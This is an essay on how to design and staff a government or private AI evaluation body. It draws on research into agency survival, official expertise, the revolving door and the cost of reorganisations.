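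The draft Great American AI Act would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. It makes sense to protect an evaluator from a developer that sues over an unfavourable report. But an evaluator that leaves a test environment open has usually been careless rather than wilful, so a company that suffered a break-in as a result might be unable to sue. Congress could solve this by protecting evaluators only from lawsuits over their findings.

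### Should testing start outside government?

Pay is the best reason to start outside government. CAISI has trouble offering a senior researcher even half what a company pays, and a private body would have no federal pay limit. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that an expanded CAISI would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. If six developers split that equally, each would pay $11 million to $26 million a year, which the biggest could easily afford.

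A government can also get around its pay limits, with an allowance like the British taskforce's or a federally funded research centre. High pay does not stop evaluators from wanting to work for a developer later, so Nguyen and colleagues also want scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules.

A private body could also start without waiting for Congress and change its tests without a long official procedure. The evidence for this advantage is weak so far. Five months after Hassabis published his plan, no such body existed, whereas the British taskforce became a permanent institute within about seven months of its announcement. The taskforce had a host with money, offices and legal authority, while Hassabis's body would have to negotiate all of these with companies that compete with each other.

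Money promised in advance would make a private body more secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board members' contracts are with the trust's legal entity, not Meta, and nobody can end one without the trustees' consent. But the board still relies on Meta to add money periodically. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers share the costs of the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, so neither is its only source of income. The institute also has separate committees to oversee and review its research.

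Distance from politics is harder to secure. The White House dismissed Collin Burns as head of CAISI after four days. It could not have dismissed the head of a private body that way, or ordered the body to stop publishing. But a private body with real power needs a government supervisor, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president has had more control over most of the agencies that could supervise it.

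A body funded by industry can still face political pressure through appointments. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors, as a private nonprofit funded by compulsory fees from companies, and Kalkar and colleagues use it as a model for their fund. The SEC appoints the board's members. In 2021, under a Democratic chairman, the SEC removed the board's chair, and in 2025 a Republican SEC chairman asked another chair to resign. FINRA is more independent of politicians because its members and its board choose most of its governors, but that also gives the industry more influence. Congress could reduce both risks by having several institutions, such as a scientific academy, a standards body and a consumer group, each appoint some members of an AI body's board.

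## What studies of many agencies show about placement, survival and expertise

People study the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the National Transportation Safety Board and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau partly because all three still exist. Anyone who looks only at surviving agencies may credit an agency's design for what was due to luck or strong political support. Research on hundreds of agencies helps correct this, though it also has gaps.

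### Why well-known agencies mislead

In a 1976 study, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman examined 421 government agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. If a government opened ten agencies in 1930 and closed six of them by 1970, a researcher who checked only in 1923 and 1973 would count just the four survivors and would overestimate how long agencies last.

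Politics also affects where an agency is placed. Moe (1989), in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, argued that an agency's opponents help to design it and push for structures that make it less effective, such as ways for politicians to interfere and procedures for appealing or delaying decisions. If such an agency later fails, the cause may be its weak design or opponents who were strong from the start. Similarly, a popular agency may get a statute and secure funding because it is popular, and might have lasted without them.

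### How long agencies last

David Lewis, an American political scientist, used the US government's official directory to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He left out advisory commissions, research institutions and offices too small for the directory. Of the 426 agencies, 251 no longer existed at the end of 1997. His paper gives this share as 62 percent, but the counts work out to 59 percent.

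Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if another agency took over its staff. The 59 percent therefore measures how often the government discards an organisation, and is weak evidence of how often it stops doing the work. The Atomic Energy Commission counts as ended in 1975, although its safety staff carried on at the NRC. Four narcotics agencies ended when the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, and supporters of stricter enforcement welcomed the change.

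Lewis studied what raises the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. If ten of 100 new agencies close in the first year, the hazard rate is 10 percent. If nine of the remaining 90 close in the second year, the rate is still 10 percent, even though fewer agencies have closed. At that rate, about 35 of the 100 would be left after ten years.

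The hazard rate was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. In the example, it would rise from 10 percent to almost 17 percent. If the other party held the White House for all ten years, about 16 agencies would survive instead of 35. The hazard rate more than tripled when one party had controlled both the White House and the House of Representatives at an agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. Agencies were safer when the parties shared power, probably because an agency needs only one supportive branch to protect it.

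These figures understate what a hostile government can do to an agency, because CAISI and the consumer bureau would both count as survivors no matter how much the Trump administration has weakened them.

### Whether insulation helps

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) used almost the same data to test whether agencies lasted longer if Congress had insulated them from the president. It estimated each agency's chance of lasting fifty years.

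| Feature of the agency | Chance of lasting 50 years with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from normal review by the White House budget office | Close to 60 percent | 20 percent |
| Regulates an industry or activity | 48 percent | 25 percent |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 35 percent | 25 percent |

The chance of lasting fifty years was also 20 to 30 percentage points higher for agencies created by statute than for those created by executive action. Agencies whose leaders had to come from both parties were more than twice as likely to last that long as agencies without that requirement.

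Lewis's explanation is that the presidency can switch parties suddenly, while the views of the median member of Congress change slowly. An agency that the president cannot easily redirect will probably stay close to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish it. Lewis could not test this explanation directly because no measure of policy worked across so many agencies.

Contrary to a common assumption, Lewis found that agencies with a single head were about three times as likely to last fifty years as agencies led by a commission, after accounting for their other features. Commissions did well only when they also had party balance and fixed terms, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has since weakened the protection that fixed terms give.

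The fifty-year estimates are weaker than they look because they are mostly projections from agencies observed for less time. The data stop in 1997, so Lewis could have observed a full fifty years only for agencies created in 1946 or 1947.

The large effect of the budget exemption may be overstated. Most of the exempt agencies had the exemption from the beginning, but some gained it later, and Lewis could not tell which. An agency has to survive for a while to gain the exemption later, so the exempt group would look durable even if the exemption had no effect. The result for fixed terms is the least certain in the study.

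Lewis also tried to separate the effects of an agency's design from those of the politics around it. He accounted for its size, the type of work it did, whether Congress had meant it to be temporary, and whether different parties controlled the White House and Congress when it began. But he admits he had no good measure of how much support each agency had from the people it served. A popular agency could have both a strong statute and a long life without either causing the other.

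Both studies use nearly the same agencies, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Lewis also contradicts Kaufman, who found no difference between agencies created by law and those created by executive decision. Lewis's sample is much better, so his finding is more believable, but it covers a period that ended almost thirty years ago.

Despite these doubts, the results suggest that designers of a US agency should worry less about protecting its leaders from dismissal and more about its legal basis and funding. *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation*, from the conservative think tank AEI, also treats protection from dismissal as only one part of independence.

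Lewis's findings apply better to a new AI regulator than to a testing team, because he left out research institutions and very small offices. A team of a few dozen scientists inside a standards agency resembles both.

Insulation can also last too long. In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the country's waterways, because "transportation should be no political football". As president in the 1940s, he complained that transport policy was incoherent and supported putting it under a single department. If nobody can reorganise an AI body, it might still be testing in 2040 for the threats of 2026.

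### Why officials become experts

An agency also needs staff willing to spend years learning its work. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses a mathematical model to show why someone might do this for less than a company would pay.

Some of the knowledge an official needs, such as how an agency's records work or how a particular policy affects the people it covers, is useful mainly in that job. Learning it takes effort, and part of that effort is wasted if the official later loses the job or has no say in decisions. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

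The model has two kinds of official. "Zealots" care what the government does, while "slackers" care only about pay and effort. In the first period, each official can choose to become an expert. They may then stay for a second period or leave for a better-paid job elsewhere. The legislature decides how much discretion to give officials, meaning how far they can depart from the policy it would otherwise choose.

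Suppose an engineer who cares about preventing biological attacks joins an AI evaluation body. These invented numbers put everything she cares about on one scale. Becoming an expert takes effort that she counts as a loss of 10 points, and making better decisions during her first years is worth 7 points to her. If she stays afterwards with wide discretion, her influence is worth 8 points more to her than leaving the work to a successor, but she gives up pay worth 4 points, so her net gain from staying is 4.

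| | Secure job, wide discretion | Half a chance of keeping the job, wide discretion | Secure job, little discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better decisions in the first years | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Expected net gain from staying | 4 | 2 | 0, because she leaves |
| Effort of becoming an expert | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Total | 1 | −1 | −3 |

An official who cares about policy becomes an expert only if she has both job security and discretion. A secure job with no influence gives her little reason to turn down a higher salary, and discretion is not enough if she may be dismissed before she can use it. A slacker gains nothing from better decisions or discretion, so he never makes the effort to become an expert and leaves for the higher salary.

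The legislature therefore gets expertise only from people with strong views. Gailmard and Patty conclude that "neutral competence", the traditional ideal of expert civil servants who carry out any policy equally well, is impossible under their assumptions. If officials' views are too far from the legislature's, the legislature will prefer to give them no discretion and accept a staff of short-term clerks. In the model, if almost every recruit is a zealot, each also has less reason to become an expert, because a successor will probably do the work anyway.

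Gailmard and Patty have no data, so they can show that the argument is consistent but not how many officials think this way. They also rule out bonuses for expertise, partly because the American civil service had rarely used them. An agency with more freedom over pay might attract some neutral experts.

For an AI evaluation body, the argument supports giving staff secure jobs and some choice over what they research. The body will probably have to employ people with strong views about AI risk, which makes written doctrine more valuable. Examiners could have wide freedom to choose which dangers to study, but much less to decide, after seeing the results, what counts as a pass.

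### Who leaves, and where they go

The same reasoning suggests that a new president who takes decisions away from officials removes much of what kept the experts among them in public service. Experts with moderate views may leave first, while colleagues with stronger views stay in the hope of a friendlier president. The agency would then lose expertise and become less moderate.

The recent departures from the NRC and the government's cybersecurity agency are consistent with this but do not prove it, because hiring freezes and job cuts would shrink an agency even if its staff kept the same discretion. To separate the causes, a researcher would need to follow the same offices through several changes of president and compare the ones each president favoured with the ones he opposed.

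The "revolving door" between regulators and industry may weaken oversight or strengthen it, so its overall effect is hard to judge. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer might overlook its mistakes, but she might also work harder, since a company will pay more for someone who has shown that she can find faults others miss. An examiner who used to work for a developer knows where problems tend to be hidden, but she may share her former colleagues' assumptions.

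Counting job moves cannot show which effect is stronger. A better study would compare an examiner's reports on the company that later hired her with her reports on its competitors, and with other examiners' reports on the same company. An AI evaluation body could collect this evidence with little effort by keeping its test logs and recording where its staff work after they leave. Until then, nobody can say whether banning staff from later jobs in industry would make its tests stricter.

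Gailmard and Patty allow for a revolving door, but assume that expertise does not raise private pay so much that slackers would acquire it for the money. That assumption may fail in AI, where developers will pay for people who can get past a frontier model's safeguards. Staff might learn this skill at public expense and leave within two years. The public would still benefit from their work in that time, but the body would have to keep training replacements.

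Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) built a model in which an agency uses wages and promotion standards to encourage committed staff to learn and stay. The right policies differ greatly depending on how much companies value the agency's expertise. This too is theory, but it is a good reason not to copy a nuclear or transport agency's personnel rules for AI examiners.

### What reorganisation costs

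Moving an office takes money and time even if all the staff stay. Most British estimates come from the Institute for Government, a think tank. Its 2019 report *Creating and dismantling government departments* puts the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more, and estimates that lost productivity while staff adjust could cost up to £34 million.

Journalists disagree about how to add these figures up. *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019) treats £34 million as the total, made up of £15 million in direct costs and £19 million in lost work. The Guardian's *Labour's new public bodies are likely to come at a high cost* (2024) adds the £34 million to the £15 million, for a total of £49 million. In its own summary, the institute calls the £34 million a "further" cost, which supports the higher total.

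According to Dunton, who writes for Civil Service World, the estimate of lost work assumes that a fifth of the staff become 20 percent less productive for ten months. That is only 4 percent of the department's work over that period. A small team that moves as a whole could lose a larger share, because the change may affect everyone. If a hundred experts each became 20 percent less productive, the body would in effect lose twenty of them for ten months. Dunton adds that reorganisations can take much longer.

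The cost of setting up a department varies widely. Civil Service World's *Beef up select committees to prevent "disruptive" Whitehall rejigs* reports the Institute for Government's estimates of £15 million for the energy and climate department's first year, more than £30 million for the environment department and almost £175 million for the Department for Work and Pensions. The institute explains that the last figure is unusually high mainly because the new department's staff received a more generous pay settlement. A small AI body could raise its examiners' pay for far less, but combining teams on different pay scales could still be expensive.

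The £15 million figure is at best a rough guide to the cost of setting up a testing body. In the Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010), it covers the extra staff and buildings that a new team of ministers needs in the first year. A testing body has no ministers, though it may need secure computers that a policy department does not. *What does civil service reorganisation mean for taxpayers?*, by the TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, says the 2019 figure seems to come from the 2010 cost model. If so, the 2019 figure does not independently confirm the estimate.

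The Institute for Government found that the British government keeps little information about what reorganisations cost or achieve, so the Institute's estimates cannot show whether a particular move was worth the money. They do show that a separation needs its own budget. According to the Institute for Government (2019), the Treasury expects reorganisations to pay for themselves, so officials spend time looking for fairly small sums when they should be doing the new organisation's work.

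Repeated moves are especially wasteful because each one interrupts the work before the previous one has had time to bring benefits. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop made this complaint about the abolition of the UK AI Security Institute's first host. A £15 million bill would be nearly a quarter of the institute's annual budget before October's increase.
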